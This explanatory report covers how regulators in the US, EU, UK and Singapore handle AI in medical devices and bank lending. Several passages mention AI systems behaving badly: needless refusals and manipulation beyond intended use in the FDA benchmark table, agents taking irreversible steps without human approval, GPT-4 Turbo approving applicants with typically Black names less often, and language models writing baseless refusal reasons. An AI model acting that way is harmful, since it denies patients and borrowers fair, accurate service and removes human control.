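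A developer normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this by getting the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and how the developer will test them. The FDA explains in a clearance letter that, by law, a change consistent with an approved plan does not need a new 510(k). These plans suit changes that the developer chooses and can describe in advance. They work less well for a base model rented from a supplier, who can change it without asking the developer.

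The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers devices from design to monitoring. It recommends that developers report performance by traits such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and by hospital and equipment where relevant. Yoo and Bailey still described it as a draft in late 2025 in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, but a developer that ignored it would risk delays when reviewers asked for the same results.

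### Whether any authorised device uses generative AI

Reports conflict on whether any authorised AI medical device uses generative AI. MedTech Dive wrote in August 2026 that most do not, but a government spokesperson later told the same outlet that none does. The consultancy Innolitics disagrees in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), pointing to UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. When the company announced the clearance in June 2026, it described UpDoc as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026).

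The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, classifies UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator, and its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions a language model or generative AI. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it, and the software calculates each dose from those rules. The predicate, meaning the existing device UpDoc was compared with, is d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system.

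The company's account and the FDA's summary are compatible if a language model handles the conversation and fixed rules set the dose. But the spokesperson's "none" would then be hard to defend. The FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate their input data to produce new content, including text (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A language model that talks to patients fits this definition. Most likely, one authorised device contains generative AI that the FDA did not clear to make the dosing decision. The public records do not confirm that the cleared version contains the language model.

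The clearance summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company instead supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the product safely. The patients in these studies varied in their experience with technology and in how well they managed their diabetes, but the summary gives no error rates for any group.

Fixed dosing rules prevent a language model from inventing a dose, but they do not protect against a wrong input. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records a blood sugar of 150, the rules will calculate a dose for 150. Such errors could be more common for people with strong accents. The approved change plan lets UpDoc add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin without a new 510(k), provided that the dosing logic stays fixed and every software test passes. It would be sensible to measure how often the app records a wrong number in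 each language before adding it.

### The grid in the 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with its most detailed ideas yet on generative AI and 26 questions for the public. The paper sets no policy and is not draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Formal policy could take years. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

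The paper starts with a grid that judges risk by what the software does and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The examples below come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), except for the two in the third row, which are invented.

| Activity | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | | A cardiovascular risk score |
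| Directs someone towards an action | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Ordering a routine blood test | Changing the dose of a blood thinner |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Risk rises towards the bottom right of the table. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not move the instruction to the first row. A tool for patients may count as riskier than the same tool for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as harm, so a chatbot could not pass a safety test just by overstating the urgency of every case.

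Covington notes, though, that the grid doesn't settle which software counts as a device, how much evidence each part of it requires, or how it relates to Classes I to III.

### Ten benchmark elements

Because nobody can test a chatbot on everything a patient might type, the FDA suggests assessing its competence, much as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. Developers would start with benchmarks covering up to ten elements, chosen according to the device's use and risk.

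| Area | Element | What a test might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Delay in recommending urgent care as symptoms worsen |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Manipulation that pushes it beyond its intended use, or needless refusals |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated evidence |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Ignorance of current guidelines or drug interactions |
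| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, or settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Wrong doses for a patient's weight or kidney function |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Confusing or coercive language |
| Generalisability | Robustness and repeatability | Answers that change between runs or when the question is reworded |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects, accents or literacy levels |
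| Agents | Acting through other software | Unnoticed tool errors, or irreversible steps without human approval |

The repeatability element could reveal the random errors that a worst-of-k score measures, but only if the FDA asks for the worst answers as well as the average agreement between runs. The group element covers more than race and sex, which is useful for voice agents, but it could not by itself reveal a hidden group, such as patients without a chest drain.

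Treating groups as one element out of ten could also let a developer report medical knowledge by group but emergency recognition only as an average, even though failing to recognise an emergency is more dangerous. Reporting every relevant safety element by group would prevent this, although small groups would need many more test cases.

The paper would apply these tests to the finished device, not to the base model alone. This makes sense because instructions, filters and further training can change a model's answers. Graders, including language models, should be independent of both the device maker and the base model's developer. Doctors would still need to check a sample of the grades, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. The paper also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, become too easy or fail to represent real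 patients.

Covington points out that many of the proposed methods correspond to familiar steps, such as performance testing before sale and clinical validation. But testing repeated runs, long conversations and manipulation would still add substantial work for a developer used to testing classifiers.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not carry over to patients, so the paper proposes a further step it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and exposure to patients:

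1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The developer runs the device on past patients' data.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs during real care, but staff do not see its output.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors describe symptoms to the device.
4. **Clinician review.** Doctors judge the device's output on real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** Researchers follow patients while the device is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

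The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study, which is reasonable for a low-risk tool. Testing a triage chatbot with actors playing patients would fill an important gap, because most of the tests described earlier gave the model a single written message and no chance to ask questions. But actors know what illness they are portraying, and a few hundred conversations are too few to show that dangerous errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 100 conversations.

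When there is no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of doctors or with a median doctor. The median doctor is the easier standard to meet, because a panel can correct its members' mistakes. Under either standard, a device could match the doctors overall but do worse for one group of patients, so the comparison has to cover each group too.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

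The paper's most important idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. Developers could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent doctors review a sample of real outputs, and watch for changes in the inputs or results. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one set of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it earns revenue. Innolitics earns money by helping companies through this process, but the argument about unpredicted failures is sound, especially for base models that change often.

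The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence is being collected. Suppose a model detects 45 of 50 cases in a small group before sale. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the test does not show that the model meets an 85% minimum. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a developer would need about 360 cases for a good chance of showing this. If each hospital sees 50 such cases a year, 20 hospitals could collect them in a little over four months, but one hospital would need about seven years. If the true sensitivity were 79%, the model would miss about 40 more of those 360 cases than if it were 90%.

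The trade therefore makes most sense for a widely used product when the hospitals using it pool confirmed diagnoses by group and a doctor independently checks the output in the meantime. It makes little sense for a rare disease or for a device that acts on its own. It also depends on a credible way to stop sales, because withdrawing a product that hundreds of hospitals rely on is harder than refusing to authorise it in the first place.

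### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA received hundreds of comments by the October deadline (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the companies that make generative AI medical devices to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

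When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in general, device companies' lobby groups opposed requiring monitoring for every device and wanted the agency to use its existing rules, while patients asked for stronger reporting, according to MedTech Dive. In a similar, earlier dispute over generative AI, the industry group AdvaMed held that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

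The companies have a point about universal requirements, since monthly checks by doctors would be excessive for a tool that suggests creams for a rash. The doctors' groups are right that only the developer can see results from every customer and correct the model. But the developer needs each hospital's help to find out how the model performs with that hospital's scanners and patients. A workable division would make the developer responsible for testing and correcting the product, and the hospital for supplying confirmed outcomes and using the product as intended. Owens says that vendors should keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening", so the developer's part would need enforcement.

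Some developers welcome more rules. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of regulations. Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to administrative tools until the FDA clarifies what it wants.

### A confidential file on the base model

A device maker often knows little about the base model it uses. The paper suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file describing the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its performance across groups. The developer could also promise notice of updates in the file. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. The FDA already has a similar system for drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can disclose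 its ingredients to the agency without revealing them to the drug company.

Such a file would help an FDA reviewer spot a flaw shared by dozens of devices. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product is safe and effective. Hospitals might not see the file. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A company that sells a general model to millions of customers may not want to do extra work for a few device makers, so the scheme would probably need a legal duty or pressure from large buyers.

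The paper also asks how device makers should detect and respond to the supplier's updates. Covington mentions technical controls and contracts as options. A contract could keep the tested version available.

### The AI Act's high-risk requirements

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require much of what the FDA is only discussing. A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also classifies some stand-alone uses as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients and credit scoring, which the next section covers.

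The main requirements are:

- **Data.** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** The system must perform at an appropriate level throughout its life. Its instructions must state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
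- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

The rules use words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate", which leaves technical standards and the bodies that assess devices to set the pass mark. A developer could disclose a sensitivity of 70% for one group and 90% for everyone else without breaking a numerical limit, though an assessor could decide that 70% is not appropriate. The oversight rule is also weak, because the trials of automation bias suggest that making doctors aware of the bias is not enough to prevent it.

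The data rule is difficult to meet with a base model whose training data are secret. The Act therefore requires a written agreement under which the model's supplier gives the device maker the information and technical access it needs to comply. This requirement is stronger than the FDA's voluntary file, and a supplier that violates it can be fined. The agreement still may not give the device maker the training data.

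### The 2026 delay

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed stand-alone uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The main reason was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A triage chatbot that is also a medical device seems to fall into both categories, so its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

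If a developer sells the first unit of a device model before the new requirements start in August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting them as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption for existing devices means hospitals don't have to replace working tools all at once. But it also gives developers a reason to launch before August 2028 and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would help a poorly served group.

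### Sensitive data in bias tests

Testing how well a model works for different ethnic groups requires data on patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects as sensitive. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation replaced this provision with a broader one that also covers hospitals that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems and models. The new provision already applies, so developers can use this data to test for bias before the high-risk requirements begin.

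The conditions are strict. Users may process the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect it, restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. For everyone except developers of high-risk systems, the provision permits this use of data but does not require testing.

Another condition bars them from passing the data to anyone else. This could make it harder to pool enough data on small groups, since 20 hospitals could not rely on this provision to send patients' ethnicity to the developer. They might have another legal basis for sharing it. Each hospital could also run the same test and share only the totals, such as 46 of 50 cases detected. Very small totals can still identify patients, so the hospitals would need to check that the results were anonymous.

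### How EU device law fits with the Act

EU device law already requires clinical evidence, monitoring after sale and, for most diagnostic software, an outside assessment. It will apply alongside the AI Act. The 2026 regulation removed machinery, but not medical devices, from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly.

The body that assesses a device under device law will check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure, so developers will not need two separate approvals. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, only about six months before the product rules start. A shortage of designated bodies could therefore delay new devices.

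The overlap between the AI Act and device law may shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act requirements because product law already protects people at least as well. This could remove duplicate paperwork on risk management. Limiting the data requirements is harder to justify, because device law has no equivalent rules on representative training data. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the same category as machinery. If that becomes law, the high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to medical devices, and patient protection will depend on what the EU writes into device law.

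### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, medical AI falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The British regulations are based on older EU directives and put some software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare compliance themselves. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes, where it would need an outside assessment.

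Stronger rules on monitoring medical devices took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers must collect and review evidence on their devices in use and report serious incidents. These rules should reveal dramatic failures, but a doctor who discovers a missed tumour a year later may not connect it with the software that cleared the scan. The MHRA's AI Airlock programme lets developers and regulators test ways of assessing medical AI. In 2025 the government also set up a national commission to advise on new rules. Great Britain accepts many devices approved under EU law, so a developer that sells the same device in both markets may end up meeting the AI Act's requirements in Britain too.

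## What financial regulators require

A bank, unlike the maker of a diagnostic device, can usually start using a new credit or fraud model without a regulator's approval. The main exception is models used to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors instead examine how the bank manages its models. In the United States, the main guidance on this no longer covers generative AI and sets no minimum accuracy for any group of customers.

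### How US banks manage model risk

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The right-hand column applies the guidance to an invented bank that uses payment histories to predict defaults on car loans.

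| Practice | What it involves | Car-loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Listing models in use or development, with enough detail to understand their risks | The list shows that the credit-card team uses the same base model |
| Materiality | Judging how much a model matters from its purpose and the amount of business that depends on it | The score decides most car loans, so it gets a thorough review |
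| Conceptual soundness | Examining the design, assumptions and choice of data | Reviewers compare the network with a simpler model |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparing predictions with what happened | The bank compares predicted and actual defaults |
| Monitoring | Checking whether the model still works as customers and markets change | Staff watch for a drift in scores after a rise in unemployment |
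| Effective challenge | Criticism from experts who are independent and have the standing to force changes | A reviewer outside the lending team can block the model |
| Supplier validation | Assessing bought models by the same principles | The bank tests the supplier's model on its own past loans |

Outcomes analysis is the practice most likely to reveal a failure in one group, but only if the bank splits the results by group. Suppose a model predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 310 occur, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the 1,000 borrowers with thin credit files, however, it predicts 30 defaults and 60 occur, while among the other 9,000 it predicts 270 and 250 occur. The guidance lets each bank decide which comparisons suit its model, so a bank could check only the total and miss the failure.

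Banks generally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it if the bank takes account of the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use.

Banks, like hospitals, have difficulty validating a supplier's model because the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. The bank should still try to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a reprint of the same text, says that a bank should document and evaluate any changes it makes to customise a supplier's model. Further training a base model on the bank's own customer data would be one such change.

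### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The new guidance replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how US banks managed models since 2011.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of model risk | Potential for "adverse consequences" | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |
| Banks | All, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| Models | Methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
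| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned, so the general definition applied | Excluded |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Loss of a supplier's model | Banks should have a contingency plan | No equivalent |
| Failure to comply | No promise about criticism | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a move to a more flexible, principles-based approach. The change in the last row is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 was not legally binding either, and supervisors can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. But an examiner who finds that a bank never validated an important model now has to show one of those two things and can no longer rely on the guidance alone.

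The narrower definition of model risk may matter more to customers. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 500 creditworthy applicants a year, each of whom would have earned the bank $800. The $400,000 loss is trivial for a bank with $50 billion in assets, but some of the applicants cannot buy the car they need to get to work. Because the guidance's examples of harm are financial losses, errors in accounts and bad management decisions, a bank that follows it carefully could rank this failure as immaterial.

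The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guide on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC said in the same bulletin that the agencies would ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether they have published that request; the introduction to the OCC's November framework for examiners cites the April guidance but no request for information.

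### One bank with two models

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses two foundation models to decide on loans. One estimates an applicant's probability of default from their payment history. The other, a language model, extracts the applicant's income and debts from payslips, tax returns and bank statements.

SR 26-2 covers the default score because the score is a quantitative estimate from a complex statistical method. However, some payment models could be called generative, because they learn by predicting a customer's next transaction, much as language models learn by predicting the next word. The guidance does not define "generative". The sensible reading is to classify a model by how the bank uses it, and a model that outputs only a score generates no content.

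The language model is generative, so SR 26-2 does not cover it. Under a footnote in the guidance, the bank should determine the right controls through its own risk management and governance. If the bank rents the model, it should also follow the regulators' 2023 guidance on suppliers, which the consultancy Tyche Consulting says still applies to rented models. The general duty to operate safely and the lending laws apply to both models.

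The two models are harder to separate in practice, because the language model may supply data to the default score. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and the language model gets the income wrong in 12% of their files and 2% of the others. That makes 300 wrong figures, or 3% overall, and 120 of them concern the self-employed. If the bank validates the default score only on figures that people have checked, it will miss these errors. SR 26-2 treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of testing it, so the bank has good reason to test the score on the language model's figures too, even though the language model is out of scope.

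Because of the exclusion, the guidance also would not cover a language model that the bank asked to recommend approvals and interest rates directly, as Bowen and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo, even though its errors would do more harm than a misread payslip. The guidance also usually applies only to banks above a certain size. Customers Bank, which is using OpenAI's models to prepare loan papers, falls below that threshold, with nearly $26 billion in assets.

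### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners of national banks. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary fraud models. The framework mostly concerns generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already covers other systems.

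It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The last column applies them to the language model above and is invented.

| Pillar | Subject | Loan-file example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may extract figures but not recommend a decision |
| Risk | The consequences if its output is wrong | A wrong income could cause a refusal or an unaffordable loan |
| Control | Ways to prevent harmful or unauthorised actions | An underwriter checks each figure against the document |
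| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | A named executive receives monthly error reports |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures, contains them and keeps working | Staff can go back to reading files by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls work | The bank repeats its tests whenever the supplier updates the model |

Controls could become stricter as the possible harm grows. The framework includes an illustrative way to sort uses into risk tiers. It bases risk more on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people supervise it than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Judging risk this way is better than SR 26-2's exclusion, under which whether the guidance applies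 depends on the type of technology.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank may consider, including whether it can reverse a decision and how a failure would affect customers. Reversibility is close to the first section's test for safety-critical decisions. An account freeze that forces a shop to close would be hard to reverse and would seriously harm the customer.

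How much testing is done, and how independent the testers are, may depend on how important the use is. Banks may also adapt their usual validation to models that give different answers on different runs or that a supplier keeps updating. A yearly review would be little use if the supplier changed the model every month. Supplier risk belongs to the assurance pillar, and internal reports may cover concentrations, such as several important systems depending on one supplier.

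According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This comes close to asking for worst-case evidence, but a failure in one group need not be rare. In the example above, the language model misreads the income of one self-employed applicant in eight, and the bank would find this only by splitting its results by employment type. The framework also mentions whether data are representative, so an examiner might ask about the self-employed.

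The OCC's framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks even to assess themselves against it, and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, banks that know what examiners may ask have an obvious reason to prepare answers.

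National banks are also a minority. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners. But many of the largest banks are national banks, so the OCC's framework affects a much larger share of customers than of banks.

### The dispute over lighter supervision

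Defenders of the new approach point out that caution also has drawbacks. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that SR 26-2 recognises the risk of not using models, whereas SR 11-7 was meant to fight the risk of using bad ones. While a bank spends a year validating a better fraud model, its customers are left with the worse one. The regulators also argue that practices suited to one bank may not suit another, and that generative AI is changing too quickly for detailed guidance. For example, rules written for the chatbots of 2023 would have been little help with agents that move money.

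The same article warns of a "governance gap" between employees who question an AI tool's output and those who assume somebody else has checked it. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers now have to work out the risks themselves, especially the risks of AI agents. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but this is weak evidence about banks because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021 and the lawsuits come from every industry.

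Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Banks can also use voluntary guides. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes one that adapts a general framework from the US standards agency NIST to financial services.

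Harker's argument depends on examiners having the time and authority to use their tools, and both are shrinking. In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A month later, the head of the OCC limited how many days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

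The lighter approach is easiest to defend for risks that fall on the bank, which already has reason to avoid lending to people who will default. It is harder to defend when the risks fall on customers, because the bank loses much less from the 500 wrongful refusals than the applicants do. Consumer law is supposed to protect those applicants.

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a US lender to tell applicants about a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must also give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards isn't enough. The law makes no exception for complex models, so the duty covers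 both of the bank's models in the earlier example.

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so the reasons for a refusal are easy to find. The regulation's official commentary accepts comparing the refused applicant's points with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed average 35 points for the length of their credit history, 40 for income and 25 for card balances, and a refused applicant gets 10, 30 and 22. The shortfalls are 25, 10 and 3 points, so the main reason is a short credit history, followed by income.

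A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor. Suppose irregular wages and rising card debt together add 10 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk, but neither adds anything alone, while a short credit history alone adds 7. If the lender measures each factor by removing it and recalculating the risk, wages and card debt each count for 10 percentage points and rank above credit history. If the lender instead divides the joint effect equally, as the popular Shapley method does, they count for 5 each and credit history ranks first. Both calculations are correct, so when a model uses hundreds of factors and the letter lists four, the choice of method can determine which ones the applicant sees.

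Agarwal and colleagues found that the reasons language models write may be vague or have no basis in the application. A lender that copied such reasons into a letter would probably break the law.

When a lender gives specific reasons for refusing credit, the applicant can catch some individual errors. A self-employed person told that their income was too low can check the figure and find that the model misread a tax return. But they cannot tell from the refusal letter that the lender makes this mistake six times as often for the self-employed. The duty to give reasons doesn't generally cover declined card payments, so a customer whom a fraud model wrongly blocks may never learn why.

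### Lending discrimination after the 2026 changes

Until recently, US lenders could also face disparate-impact claims. In a typical case, the challenger first showed that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, and the lender then showed that the practice served a legitimate business need. The challenger could still win by showing that a less harmful practice would meet that need. This last step gave lenders a reason to search for models with similar accuracy and smaller gaps between groups.

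In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement, and the OCC stopped examining banks for it that July. The test disappeared from Regulation B a year later, as described earlier. What remains is as follows:

- Intentional discrimination is still illegal for every kind of loan.
- The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans, as the Supreme Court held in 2015.
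- Some states enforce their own rules. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that included failing to test its AI underwriting for disparate impact.
- Borrowers can still argue in court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, a question the Supreme Court has not decided.

A car lender in a state without its own rule now has much less legal reason to compare its results across racial groups. If its language model approves applicants with typically Black names slightly less often, as GPT-4 Turbo did, the name changes the decision. That looks like unequal treatment, but the lender didn't intend it and may not know about it, and it is unsettled whether a claim based on intent would succeed. A lender that never tests for the gap may be in a safer legal position than one that finds it and keeps using the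 model, which would discourage testing.

Disparate-impact law compares outcomes across groups and never required equal accuracy. It helped with accuracy testing mainly by making lenders collect or infer the group data they would also need for those tests.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the requirements for data, accuracy and oversight in the previous section will apply to them from December 2027. For most lenders' models, the developer will check its own compliance, with no outside assessment required, and the national financial supervisor will enforce the rules. Before first using a high-risk credit model, lenders will also have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm.

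The bank's default score would therefore be high-risk when it assesses a person, but not when it assesses a company. The language model could be exempt if it only copied income figures from payslips, because the Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory job. If it judged how reliable an applicant seemed, it would probably count as high-risk, because the exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people.

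The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its credit-scoring category. Banks have legal duties to fight financial crime, delays let money disappear, and published details could help criminals avoid detection. These are good reasons for secrecy and speed, but weaker reasons for an exemption from checking whether the data are representative. A model that froze the accounts of honest immigrants 20 times as often as other people's could do serious harm without being high-risk under the Act. The Act's introductory text also places models that calculate banks' capital requirements outside the high-risk category, though banking rules cover those separately.

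EU privacy law already gives credit applicants some protection. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Applicants then have a right to human review and to meaningful information about the logic involved. The right to information resembles the American duty to give reasons.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

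Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out five principles for banks' models in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit harm when a model performs poorly. The statement applies to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It makes a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

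SS1/23 resembles SR 11-7 more than it does SR 26-2, and it doesn't exclude generative AI. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that summarises loan files. Under SS1/23, banks should also show that the data used to develop a model represent the customers they will use it on and contain no inappropriate bias. This tests the data rather than the model's performance, which can still be poor for a small group that the data represent in the right proportion.

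In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, explicitly including generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and judge each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply proportionate controls for fairness, human oversight, testing, suppliers and monitoring. Under Singapore's 2018 fairness principles, AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups without justification. The authority's guidelines are not law, but they have more force than SR 26-2 because how well an institution follows them can affect its risk rating, while failure to comply with SR 26-2 has no consequence by itself.

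### Evidence on the worst-served group

None of these rules requires a lender to show that its model reaches a set level of accuracy for the group on which it performs worst. The rules differ in which models they cover and in how close they come to requiring this.

| Rules | Default score | Language model reading loan files | Closest to worst-group evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Covered | Excluded | Comparing predictions with outcomes, not necessarily by group |
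| OCC framework | Mostly left to SR 26-2 | Covered, for examiners' use | Monitoring rare, seriously harmful events |
| AI Act | High-risk for personal loans | Depends on its task | Reporting performance for particular groups where appropriate |
| SS1/23 | Covered | Probably covered | Representative data without inappropriate bias |
| Singapore's proposal | Covered | Covered | Fairness controls in proportion to risk |

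The AI Act comes closest to requiring adequate performance for every group, but it sets no minimum performance level, and a developer could choose groups that leave out the worst-served one, such as people with little credit history.

Another British rule, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, addresses groups more directly. It requires firms to monitor whether some groups of retail customers get worse outcomes than others, though not whether a model is less accurate for them. A bank that followed it properly would notice if recent immigrants had far more payments blocked, but it would still have to find out how many of those payments were legitimate.
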